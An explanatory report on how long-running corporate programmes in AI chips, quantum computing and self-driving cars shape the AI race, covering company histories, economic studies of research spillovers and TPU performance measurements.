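# How Long-Term Corporate Investment in Chips, Quantum Computing and Self-Driving Cars Affects the AI Race

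## The long investments and the questions they raise

Since the mid-2000s, a few large technology companies have funded research programmes that take ten years or more to earn money, if they ever do. The best-known programmes are developing quantum computers, self-driving cars and chips for artificial intelligence (AI). The main investors are Google and its parent company Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and the chip designer Nvidia. Most of them also build AI models or supply computing to the companies that do, so their earlier research spending may have affected who can build advanced AI today, and how quickly.

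### Compute and the companies that own it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer multiplies and adds to produce answers. Training means finding good values for those numbers from examples, and inference means running the finished model each time somebody uses it. Training a leading model can occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to Schultz's article on Amazon's own site, *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies*. Inference takes far less work per request, but it continues for as long as people use the model. Compute is the general word for the computing capacity that both require.

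A computer's ordinary processor can do almost any task. An accelerator does the arithmetic of AI models much faster, but does other tasks worse or not at all. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as chips for video games. They are merchant chips, which anyone may buy. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium are custom chips, which each company designed for its own data centres.

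Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle are called hyperscalers because they own very large data centres. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models. Google belongs to both groups. It designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and sells products that use them, which economists call vertical integration. The advantage is that engineers can design each stage to suit the others. Amazon's Trainium 2 chips were individually weaker than Nvidia's best product of the time, but Amazon hoped to make up the difference by designing whole data centres around them, "down to each screw, copper wire and cooling fan", as Semafor put it.

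Competition between developers becomes a race when arriving first, or staying ahead, brings a large reward. In most industries the second-best firm still earns a decent profit, but in AI, customers, investors and researchers may all move to the leader, and a strong model can help its owner build the next one. Investors behave as if position matters. *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now 'fully awake'* (Bergen and Purnell, 2025) describes the weeks around the release of Google's Gemini 3 model. Alphabet gained nearly $1 trillion in market value, partly because of enthusiasm for its AI, while SoftBank, a large backer of OpenAI, fell to a two-month low on worries about Gemini. Share prices reflect what investors expect, and the expected reward may never come. But the expectation is enough to make companies hurry, which gives them a reason to cut short the testing of their models.

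### When the programmes began

- 1980s: IBM starts research on quantum computers, machines that calculate with the quantum states of very small systems and could solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers. IBM put the length of its effort at more than 30 years in 2016. On 4 May of that year it opened a five-qubit machine to the public over the internet, an event it recounts in IBM's *A decade of quantum on the cloud* (2026).
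- 2005: Microsoft backs a plan by the mathematician Michael Freedman for an unusually robust kind of qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer.
- 2006: NVIDIA (2006) unveils CUDA, software that lets programmers use its graphics chips for general calculation.
- 2009: Google starts its self-driving car project. It became the separate company Waymo in December 2016, according to X's *Waymo*, a history by the Alphabet division that housed it.
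- 2012: Google founds its quantum laboratory, by the account of its head, Neven (2025), in *We're scaling quantum computing even faster with Atlantic Quantum*.
- 2013: Google starts the TPU project, late in the year, according to slides by Jouppi, the chip's technical lead. The chip went into Google's data centres in 2015, and outside customers could rent TPUs from 2018.
- 2015: Amazon buys Annapurna Labs, a small Israeli chip company, for $350 million, a price that Fortune (2025) reports. Annapurna's engineers went on to design Trainium.

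These programmes all began before the current AI race, which most observers date from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. *TPU transformation* (Gartenberg, 2024), a company history, traces the TPU to a worry about speech recognition. Google estimated that if hundreds of millions of people talked to it for three minutes a day, it would need to double the number of computers in its data centres. The engineers expected to build fewer than 10,000 of the chips and ended up building more than 100,000.

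### Who pays, and why start-ups seldom can

A company with one very profitable business can fund another that loses money for years. Alphabet is the clearest case. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $127.6 billion and operating income of $40.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Advertising brought in $82.0 billion of the revenue. Other Bets, the segment that contains Waymo, earned revenue of $372 million, about 0.3 percent of the total, according to *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Amazon and Microsoft can use profits from cloud computing and software in the same way.

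The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes breaking up the large technology companies, makes the fullest case for this arrangement. ITIF's *Tip of the Iceberg* argues that investors in capital markets want their money back within five to ten years and that government grants run on even shorter cycles, so research that takes longer needs a patient owner. Amazon kept its devices division, which includes the Alexa voice assistant, going even though it lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. ITIF also cites a quarter in 2016 when Alphabet's experimental projects lost $859 million and its shares rose 6 percent after the announcement. This is weaker evidence of investors' patience than ITIF suggests, because a share price responds to all of a company's results and Alphabet's advertising business was thriving. ITIF's headline figure of $227 billion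 in research and development by five companies in 2024 includes ordinary product development, so it is larger than the amount they spent on long-term projects.

A start-up can begin a long hardware programme, but it has no other business to fund the work, and a bigger company may well end up owning it. Amazon bought Annapurna, and in October 2025 Atlantic Quantum, a quantum hardware start-up from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, joined Google.

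Nvidia's experience illustrates how much such a bet can cost a company without a large financial cushion. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Nvidia's chief executive recalls that CUDA raised the cost of each graphics chip by 50 percent when the company's gross margin was 35 percent. At that margin, a chip that sells for $100 costs $65 to make, and a 50 percent increase brings the cost to $97.50, leaving $2.50 for everything else. Gamers, who bought the chips, would not pay extra for a feature they did not use. Huang's rough recollection is that the company's market value fell from between $6 billion and $8 billion to about $1.5 billion. Ian Buck, who led the creation of CUDA, says in Computer Weekly's *CUDA at 20* that it cost billions and made no money for ten years.

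Somebody also has to be able to refuse when shareholders ask for the money back. Alphabet's founders can, because one class of its shares carries ten times the votes of another. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about 52 percent of the votes with a much smaller part of the stock, according to the shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, which opposes this arrangement. Such control helps, but it can't be a requirement, because Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia give their founders no such majority. At Nvidia, Huang had to win over his board.

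The idea that patient companies fund these programmes from their own profits fits the first decade better than it fits 2026. Alphabet's capital expenditure, its spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips, reached a record $51.4 billion in the third quarter. Its free cash flow, the cash left over after that spending, was minus $9.1 billion, according to Gerut (2026) in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031. Even the richest of these long-term investors now depends partly on outside investors. In a June prospectus, Alphabet (2026) offered the public $8.375 billion of new securities, and it offered the same amount again in a companion prospectus.

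### Three questions and some rival answers

People who argue about these investments are usually arguing about one of three things:

- Speed: does the spending bring advanced AI sooner than it would otherwise have come?
- Concentration: does it leave fewer companies able to build advanced AI?
- Racing: does it make rivals race harder, by spending faster and testing less, or does it take some of the pressure off?

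Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A cheaper chip could speed up AI and spread it more widely if its owner rents it to everybody, but if the owner keeps it in-house, it could speed up a single developer and leave the rest behind. The effect on racing is even harder to predict. A company with a ten-year head start might feel safe enough to slow down and test its models properly. Its rivals might give up, or they might become alarmed and speed up.

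Some observers expect the large, integrated technology companies to pull ahead. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credits his company's recovery to a "full-stack approach". Bergen and Purnell note that a company making its own chips, data centres and models pays fewer suppliers and has more control over the direction of the technology. Amazon has based its chip business on the same idea. Schultz writes that companies with their own silicon "will set the pace for AI".

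The customers in Schultz's article cast some doubt on that claim. In it, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as the two leading AI labs in the world. Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and OpenAI has committed to using Trainium from 2027. On this second view, a newcomer can rent chips that another company spent a decade designing and read the published research for free. OpenAI used technology that Google pioneered to build ChatGPT, the first serious threat to Google's search business in years. The reply is that renters depend on the chips' owner. In November 2025, when Bergen and Purnell were writing, developers could get TPUs only through Google's cloud, and Meryem Arik, who runs the AI start-up Doubleword, told them that a customer who adopts the chips is "locked into" it.

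Both views are mostly about chips. A sceptic can accept either and still say that quantum computers and self-driving cars hardly matter to AI. About twelve years into Microsoft's quantum programme, its early sponsor Craig Mundie imagined a quantum computer that could train the company's Cortana assistant in a day instead of a month, so that Cortana would improve 30 times faster, as Microsoft reported at the time. In 2026, Microsoft instead describes how AI agents help its quantum researchers in their work. Likewise, some of the first TPUs went to Google's self-driving project, so the chips helped the cars. ITIF would answer that nobody can tell in advance which investments will be useful. Google Brain, Google's early neural network project, also began as speculation without a clear commercial use. That is a fair argument for making many investments, but it gives no reason to think that the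 ones in quantum computing and self-driving cars have helped AI.

### Why cause and effect are hard to establish

Every programme in the timeline above is still running, and some have made their owners a great deal of money. Companies are less likely to commemorate programmes that closed. "Many others have failed in their quest to build custom chips", the analyst Ben Barringer told Bergen and Purnell, and ITIF's own examples include discontinued projects to deliver the internet by balloon and measure glucose with contact lenses. Leaving out failures can make returns look much higher than they were. Suppose that ten companies each spend $1 billion on a chip, and that one earns $5 billion while the other nine get nothing. Anyone who studies only the winner will find a fivefold return, even though the ten companies together lost half their money.

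The effect of an investment is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. CUDA is a good example because many people credit it with making modern AI possible. It was machine-learning researchers' first choice by 2012, according to The Chip Letter, a newsletter on the history of computing. The same article mentions a neural network that ran four times faster on a graphics chip than on an ordinary processor. That work appeared in 2006, the year Nvidia unveiled CUDA. The ideas behind CUDA also weren't Nvidia's alone. BTW Media traces them to a research community at Stanford University that had support from several companies and public agencies. Somebody else would probably have built something similar. The effect of Nvidia's investment depends on how much longer that would have taken, and the historical record does not show whether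 it would have been two years or ten.

Google considered building a chip for neural networks in 2006 but didn't pursue the idea until 2013, according to Google Cloud. It then had the first TPU running in its data centres 15 months after starting work. If a determined company can catch up that quickly, a long head start may be worth less than it looks. However, Google already had people exploring chip design, and the first TPU handled only inference.

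Public funding also makes it harder to judge how much credit corporate investment deserves. Chetan Nayak, who leads Microsoft's quantum hardware work, joined the company in 2005 and has been trying to build devices from theories he developed on government grants, as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) points out. If he succeeds, taxpayers will have helped fund the result.

Rich companies spend more on research, but they also do better for reasons unrelated to it. Google has TPUs, but it also has its search index, Android phones, YouTube, steady profits and DeepMind's researchers. If its models do well, any of these may be the cause. Money alone is clearly not enough. In 2007 Intel made a net profit of more than $7 billion, while AMD, Nvidia's direct rival in graphics, lost more than $3 billion. The Chip Letter excuses AMD for not matching CUDA because of these losses, but doesn't excuse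 Intel. Comparing these three companies doesn't isolate the effect of money, however, because they also differed in their products, customers and managers. A better comparison would use companies whose research spending changed for an outside reason, such as a new tax rule, that didn't otherwise affect how well they did.

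## Statistical studies of company research and its spillovers to rivals

Economists study company research using records on thousands of companies and, in a few cases, tax rules or other outside events that help separate cause from coincidence. Much of their work concerns spillovers, the benefits of one company's research that go to others who did not pay for it. Spillovers to rivals strengthen the competitors of the company that funded the research, but they could also allow its ten-year investment to speed up a whole field. Their size therefore matters both to the pace of AI and to the number of companies that can build it.

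### Why companies pay for research they cannot fully own

The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular product in mind, often turns out to be useful in an unexpected field, so a company with many kinds of product is more likely to be able to use the results. DuPont let the chemist Wallace Carothers study long-chain molecules with no practical aim because it thought any breakthrough in that part of chemistry would probably be worth something to it. The work led to nylon. In *Back to Basics* (2019), Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde tested Nelson's idea on French companies between 2000 and 2006 and found that those active in more industries put a larger share of their research money into basic research. Even so, the model they fitted to the data implies that the companies failed to capture 68 percent of the spillovers from basic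 research across industries.

Arrow (1962) explains in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* why a company can't easily sell a discovery instead. Buyers don't know what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for nothing. Patents only partly help, because a product reveals some of the idea behind it and employees take more of it with them when they change jobs. The discoverer therefore often has to profit by using the discovery, which is easier for a company that already has customers. Arrow also thought that a large corporation with many projects, each small relative to its revenue, could act as "its own insurance company" against failure. This is close to ITIF's argument for patient owners, though Arrow called such self-insurance an imperfect solution.

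Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, added that companies do research partly to learn from everybody else's. If there is a lot to learn, spillovers can encourage research instead of discouraging it. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they argued that a company needs its own experts to recognise a useful finding and apply it, and that a company which skips a field early on may never catch up. This qualifies the idea that a newcomer to AI can use published research for free, because people who can build on it are scarce and expensive.

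In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of his first paper, from nearly half a century earlier, but thought that he and Arrow had treated uncertainty too neatly. In many cases the people involved "did not even imagine the path that actually unfolded", so they couldn't have put odds on it. The early history of AI chips supports him, since Nvidia in 2006 and Google in 2013 had no way to calculate what their chips would earn from chatbots.

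### Evidence from 800,000 company papers

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, weighed the benefit to a company of using its own research against the harm of helping rivals. They looked for patents that cite any of about 800,000 scientific papers published by American companies between 1980 and 2015. A draft (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) explains the method and is the source of the estimates below. Its sample was 3,807 listed manufacturers with about 1.3 million patents.

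They start from a simple model of what a company is worth:

v = Π(d₀, d₁) − φ(r)·d₀ − γ·r

In this formula, r is the amount of research the company does and γ is the price of each unit of it. The company's own innovation is d₀ and its rival's is d₁. Π is the profit from selling products, which falls when the rival innovates more. φ(r) is what each unit of innovation costs the company, and it falls as research increases. The rival reads the company's papers, which makes the rival's innovation cheaper too, so d₁ tends to rise with r. The company should add research until the last unit saves only as much as it costs, counting both the price γ and the profit lost to a better-informed rival. Use by rivals therefore normally makes research less attractive, unless a rival's progress pushes the company to innovate more itself, which gives it more use for research.

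Arora, Belenzon and Sheer distinguished the two kinds of use by looking at who owned each citing patent. A citation from the company's own patents counts as internal. A citation from another company is weighted by how closely the two companies' sales overlap, so one from an unrelated business counts for almost nothing. Among companies whose papers received any citations, other companies' patents cited those papers 8.6 times a year on average, or 3.1 after weighting, so much of the knowledge that spills over to other companies does no direct harm to the company that produced it.

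The main comparison is between each company and itself at other times. A company went on to publish about 0.7 percent fewer papers when citations from rivals rose by 10 percent, and about 0.7 percent more when internal citations rose by the same amount. Citations to old papers and citations from the company's weaker patents brought no such increase. Market value relative to assets also rose with internal citations and fell with citations from rivals.

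These are correlations, and they could understate the harm that rivals do. When a science becomes promising, a company publishes more in it while its rivals file more patents. To address this, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer used research tax credits, which vary between American states and make research cheaper for a rival without making the science more promising. They predicted how many patents each rival would file because of the credits, and used only these predictions to estimate the effect of rival citations.

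The estimated harm then roughly doubled, to 1.4 percent fewer papers for 10 percent more rival citations. About 0.64 of an extra internal citation would make up for one from a rival. The effect on market value grew more than tenfold, but the estimate is so imprecise that it barely differs statistically from zero. The method is also weak because a rival with cheaper research may bring out better products, which hurt the company whether or not the rival read its papers. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer accept that the estimate for internal use, which the tax credits do not correct, may be too high, and they do not claim to have proved cause and effect.

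According to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021), patents were as likely to cite a company's own research as a rival's in 1990, but twice as likely to cite a rival's by 2015. Over the same period, company papers per dollar of sales fell by about 60 percent. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer calculate that the shift in citations could explain up to 40 percent of this fall. Their estimate looks too high because they multiply effects that hold for small changes by a 350 percent rise in rival citations and a 150 percent rise in internal ones. Compounding the same effects gives a fall of about 13 percent, little more than a fifth of the actual decline.

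### Large companies in the 1920s and in AI

Some American companies took up basic research because universities could not supply it. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2021) studied the 1920s and 1930s, when inventions increasingly relied on science and American universities trailed the world's best. The companies most likely to invest were large, technologically advanced and in concentrated industries, where a few sellers have most of the market. In the study, companies in such industries published 3.5 times as much research as those in competitive ones, a figure cited in ITIF's *Firms in Concentrated Industries Publish 3.5 Times More Research* (2021). Arora and colleagues suggest that these companies could keep more of the benefit of their research. The research seems to have led to novel patents and high market values. But good research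 can also help a company dominate its industry, so it isn't clear how far concentration was a cause of the research rather than a result of it.

Companies later had less need for their own laboratories as universities and start-ups began to commercialise academic discoveries. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) report in *The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America* that only a few leading companies kept investing in basic science.

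*The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (2023), by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, identifies AI and quantum computing as exceptions to this trend. It reports that companies' share of papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning rose from 10 percent in 2004 to 30 percent in 2016, and that IBM and Microsoft published more on quantum computing than the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did between 2013 and 2020.

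Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, used 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to try to explain the rise in AI. They treated the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest as the turning point. Few researchers had expected a neural network trained on graphics chips to win, and the method quickly became popular after it did. They estimated what would have happened otherwise by combining conferences in other areas of computer science into a comparison group. Relative to this group, large technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more, while universities ranked between 201 and 300 published 14 fewer.

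Ahmed and Wahed attribute part of this gap to a "compute divide" between those who could afford the new hardware and those who could not. The conference comparison is good evidence that something changed in 2012, but weaker evidence that compute was the reason, because the same companies also had private data, high salaries to offer and products to improve. The case for compute in particular rests on the vocabulary of the papers. As in the 1920s, large companies moved into research that many universities couldn't keep up with, although this time the universities were short of equipment.

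### Google and the Transformer

In June 2017, eight Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced a neural network design called the Transformer. Earlier language models mostly processed a sentence one word at a time. During training, a Transformer can compare all the words in a passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Anyone could read the paper and buy the kind of hardware the researchers used, which was eight Nvidia chips running for three and a half days to train their largest model. A year later, OpenAI released its first GPT model, whose T stands for Transformer.

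Google still used its own design, in its search engine from 2019 and later in its Gemini models. It also patented parts of the design but earned nothing from the patents. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) quotes the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla, who calls the 2017 paper a classic cautionary case because nobody paid Google for the technology.

Google lost exclusive use of the Transformer, and all eight of its designers had left by 2023, most of them to found start-ups such as Cohere and Character.AI and one to join OpenAI. In 2024, Google rehired one of the eight, Noam Shazeer, through a licensing deal with Character.AI, which he had co-founded. The Wall Street Journal put the price at $2.7 billion. The deal covered more than his return, so the figure is only a rough guide to what such researchers' knowledge is worth.

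Keeping the design secret might not have worked out better for Google. Its researchers had built on attention, a technique that Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio published in 2014, and someone else could well have taken the next step before long. Scientists also like to publish, so a company that forbids it may have trouble hiring them. Apple and Microsoft similarly profited from discoveries made at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory in the 1970s, but according to Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, the laser printer earned Xerox its investment back, at least for a time. Google may do as well or better with Gemini. The paper's effect on competition is easier to see than its effect on Google's profits, because without it OpenAI would have had to find the design itself or hire someone who knew it.

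### Are AI developers publishing less?

If companies do less research when rivals use it, AI companies should have become more guarded about their research since 2017. Conference records loosely fit this prediction. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of AI papers with industry funding rose from under 2 percent in 2015 to over 11 percent in 2020 and has since fallen by 14 percent. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers five AI conferences up to 2024, finds that papers with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021.

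The decline in companies' share began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, which is evidence against blaming the AI race. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers. The five conferences had more company authors in 2024 than in 2014, so the share may have fallen simply because universities grew faster. Companies now document their methods more thoroughly in their papers than they used to. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests this may be because what they still submit is essentially academic work by people with academic backgrounds.

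AI start-ups publish very few papers. John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford University, and his team examined 317 private AI companies, each worth more than $1 billion. They found that more than half had never produced a paper with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author. Together, the 317 companies accounted for about 0.1 percent of the AI papers published in 2025. Of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees, eight had written five or more qualifying papers. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies prefer to journals. It also can't show whether publishing has declined, because it covers each company's whole output and doesn't compare periods.

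Nur Ahmed, co-author of the 2020 conference study, described a difference between industries that may explain the low numbers. Drug companies can publish a finding and rely on a patent to protect it, but an AI company often gains little by disclosing an advance. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer likewise found the smallest decline in company science in the life sciences, where patents are strongest.

Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what independent evaluators of their models can publish, because they worry about trade secrets, according to a Reuters report summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Evaluators give the public some idea of how well a developer has tested its models, so restricting what they publish could make it easier for developers to cut corners in a race.

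Developers also have reasons unrelated to rivals for keeping research secret. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. 字母榜's *OA联手，挡得住AI这只“灰犀牛”吗？* (2026) reports that they had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. Five days earlier, Anthropic had published four papers presenting a model's results on another kind of cryptography.

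Counting papers does not show whether a company has cut its research or is doing more and keeping it secret. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer have the same problem, because they measure research by publications. DuPont did cut back, closing its central laboratory in 2016. Frontier AI developers are still hiring researchers and releasing better models, so if they publish less, they are probably holding findings back. Rivals then have to rediscover those findings or hire people who know them, which takes time and money. This secrecy may not make AI safer. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that open and secret research could both hasten the arrival of models that cause serious social and safety problems, 许 reports.

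### Knowledge outside patents and papers

Patent citations are a reasonable measure of the knowledge they cover. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer checked their citation data against a 1994 survey of laboratory directors and found that companies whose patents cited other companies' papers rated other companies' research as more useful. But OpenAI's use of the Transformer, which may be the most important spillover in AI, would hardly register in such data, because OpenAI is not a listed company and building a chatbot leaves no citation unless somebody files a patent. The sample also ends in 2015 and consists of manufacturers, so its averages may not hold for Google or Amazon.

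Know-how that people carry in their heads is even harder to measure. Arora and colleagues studied it in 2023 by looking at universities, using changes in US research budgets that came from congressional committee politics. When the supply of PhD graduates in a company's line of work rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity varies, the company's patents increased by about 53 percent and its papers by about 22 percent. More university papers, on their own, had little effect. If the same is true of knowledge from rivals, losing the researchers who wrote the Transformer paper may have hurt Google more than publishing it did. But OpenAI built its first GPT before any of those researchers had joined, which is evidence against this.

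Companies at the technological frontier seem to gain more from trained people than companies behind it. They can also better afford to hire them. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors who left North American universities for large companies between 2004 and 2018. A small competitor is therefore less likely to gain knowledge by hiring the people who have it than by reading a published paper.

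These methods are poorly suited to studying chips. Google's TPU would count in such data only through the patents and papers about it, and any savings on Google's computing bill would not appear. In Arora, Belenzon and Sheer's model, a rival's progress only hurts a company, but a rival that rents Google's chips is also a customer.

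## Measurements of what custom AI chips save

Engineering tests measure how much computing a company gets from a chip for its money and electricity, which counts of patents and papers don't show. Google's engineers have published such tests since 2017, and in September 2026 outside analysts published their own for a recent TPU. The savings affect how quickly a company can train models. They also affect how many companies can compete on equal terms, because only a company that needs very many chips can recover the cost of designing one.

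### How a TPU multiplies matrices

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Each layer takes a list of input numbers, multiplies them by a table of weights (values found in training) and adds up the products. Suppose the top row of the table is 1 and 2, the bottom row is 3 and 4, and the inputs are 5 and 6. The first output is 5 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 23, and the second is 5 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 34.

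A general processor carries this out as a series of instructions. It fetches each instruction, reads the numbers from a store beside the arithmetic circuits, calculates the result and writes it back. Modern processors do several multiplications per instruction, but they still use a lot of energy moving numbers and determining the next operation.

A TPU has a grid of simple units, each of which can only multiply two numbers and add a third. It would handle the example like this:

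1. The chip loads one weight into each unit and leaves it there, with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row.
2. The input 5 enters the top-left unit, which multiplies it by 1 and sends the result, 5, to the unit below. It also passes the original input to its neighbour on the right.
3. The top-right unit multiplies 5 by 2 and sends 10 down. At the same moment, the input 6 enters the bottom-left unit, which multiplies it by 3, adds the 5 from above and outputs 23.
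4. The bottom-right unit gets the 6 from its neighbour, multiplies it by 4, adds the 10 from above and outputs 34.

Engineers call this a systolic array because numbers move through it in regular pulses. The first TPU's array had 65,536 units, in 256 rows and 256 columns, and ran at 700 million pulses a second. Each unit could do one multiplication and one addition per pulse, which comes to about 92 trillion operations a second for the whole array.

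The chip saves power by reading each input from memory once, using it 256 times, and passing running totals directly to the next unit. Reading a large memory takes much more power than arithmetic, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). The chip also uses 8-bit whole numbers, which are usually precise enough for inference. Multiplying them can take a sixth of the energy and chip area needed for 16-bit floating-point numbers. Its control circuits take up only 2 percent of the chip.

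The grid saves nothing while it waits for weights, which come from a separate memory. To run at full speed, the first TPU had to do about 1,350 operations for every byte of weights it loaded. Google therefore grouped many users' requests into a batch and applied the same weights to all of them. Even so, the time spent loading weights from memory limited the speed of four of the six programs Google tested.

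### The first TPU and its rivals of 2015

Google compared the chip with an 18-core Intel Haswell server processor and an Nvidia K80 GPU. All three were in its data centres in 2015. The six test programs came from Google's own services and represented 95 percent of its neural network inference.

| TPU's advantage | Over the Intel processor | Over the Nvidia GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, simple average of six programs | 14.5 times | 13.2 times |
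| Speed, weighted by Google's actual use | 29.2 times | 15.3 times |
| Performance per watt, whole server | 17 to 34 times | 14 to 16 times |
| Performance per watt, without the host processor | 41 to 83 times | 25 to 29 times |

The TPU's speed advantage over the Intel chip varied widely around the averages, from 1.2 times as fast on one program to 71 times as fast on another. The TPU also benefited from a limit on response times. The developers of one program wanted 99 percent of answers within 7 milliseconds, which ruled out the big batches that make other chips efficient. Under that limit, the Intel chip reached 42 percent of its maximum output and the GPU 37 percent, while the TPU reached 80 percent.

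The Intel chip was at a disadvantage because it ran most of the programs with more precise numbers than the TPU used. Google had rewritten one program to use 8-bit numbers on the Intel chip, and that program ran about 3.5 times faster. If the others had gained as much, the TPU's lead of 41 to 83 times in performance per watt would have fallen to between 12 and 24 times. Jouppi and colleagues reported this themselves, but they worked for Google and chose the programs. They couldn't disclose what Google paid for its chips, so they used electricity as a stand-in for cost. The tests therefore show a large saving in energy but don't measure the saving in money.

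In *Google Cloud chief reveals the long game* (Lichtenberg, 2025), Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, recalls that the company knew energy would become a bottleneck. The 2017 results partly support him, since Google justified making the chip by its performance per watt. But the engineers' stated worry was the expense of doubling Google's data centres, rather than a shortage of electricity.

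### From TPU v4 to the chips of 2026

Nvidia soon narrowed the gap. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) compares a TPU from 2020 with Nvidia's A100, released the same year and made with the same generation of manufacturing technology. The comparison uses MLPerf, a benchmark to which companies submit their own results. With about 4,100 chips on each side, the TPU was 1.15 times as fast at training a language model called BERT and 1.67 times as fast at training an image model. The A100 drew 1.9 times as much power when training BERT and 1.3 times as much when training the image model.

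TPU v4 did roughly twice as much work per watt as its Nvidia rival, the A100, whereas the first TPU had done at least 14 times as much as its own Nvidia rival. The tests aren't fully comparable, because the first TPU was tested on inference and TPU v4 on training. Nvidia had also added small multiplication grids to its chips by 2020. The A100's grids were four units wide, so each input was used in four multiplications, compared with 128 on TPU v4. Jouppi and colleagues think this difference explains part of TPU v4's lower power use, but they couldn't say how much.

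"TPU v4: An Optically Reconfigurable Supercomputer for Machine Learning with Hardware Support for Embeddings" reports that TPU v4 did 2.7 times as much work per watt as TPU v3. About 40 percent of that improvement came from better manufacturing, which a company can buy even if it hasn't spent ten years designing chips.

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for five generations of training chips. Speeds in this table are in trillions of 16-bit operations a second.

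| Chip | Year | Peak speed | Chips in the largest system | Peak performance per watt (TPU v2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 46 | 256 | 1 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | 1,024 | 1.8 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | 4,096 | 4.9 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 8,960 | 5.2 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 9,216 | 29.3 |

The last column overstates Ironwood's improvement on 16-bit work, because its score counts 8-bit operations, which the chip does twice as fast as 16-bit ones. With 16-bit numbers throughout, the improvement since TPU v2 is about 15-fold, and the headline 3,600-fold growth in the speed of a whole system drops to about 1,800-fold. Models that work well with 8-bit numbers get the full benefit.

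In April 2026 Google split its eighth-generation TPU into two chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, interprets the split as an admission that training and inference need different hardware. According to StorageReview, a full system of 9,600 8t chips has nearly three times the computing power of an Ironwood system. That figure compares 4-bit operations on the new chip with 8-bit operations on the old one, so a model that needs 8-bit numbers would probably gain much less. Google claims the new chips do twice as much work per watt as Ironwood, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*.

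On 9 November 2026 Google announced two more chips, TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max, for release in 2027. The first encrypts data for banks, governments and other customers with strict security rules. The second joins two chips so that a model can take in more text at once. *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips* (Kitson, 2026) describes both as modified versions of existing chips and reports that customers have already reserved all of Google's TPUs. A better design adds little to a company's computing power if the company can't get enough chips made. Google is looking for more suppliers to ease shortages of manufacturing capacity and memory.

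### Peak speed, delivered speed and CUDA

Peak speed is how fast a chip would run if every unit were busy on every clock cycle. TPU v4's peak was 10 percent higher than that of an accelerator from Graphcore, a British start-up, yet TPU v4 was more than four times as fast on the two benchmarks that Graphcore entered. The A100 had a 13 percent higher peak than TPU v4 but was slower. Its advertised peak depends on a clock speed of 1,410 megahertz, but power limits held the clock to an average of 1,280 megahertz on BERT. Chips also lose time waiting for memory and for each other.

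Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, use 30 percent of peak speed as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia's GPUs in *TPUv7*. Google reported about 60 percent for a large language model on TPU v4. These figures come from different models and different years, so they don't show that a TPU is twice as efficient. Patel and his colleagues expect Google's Ironwood to deliver more of its peak speed than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, partly because Google mostly used its TPUs itself and so had less reason to exaggerate their peak speed.

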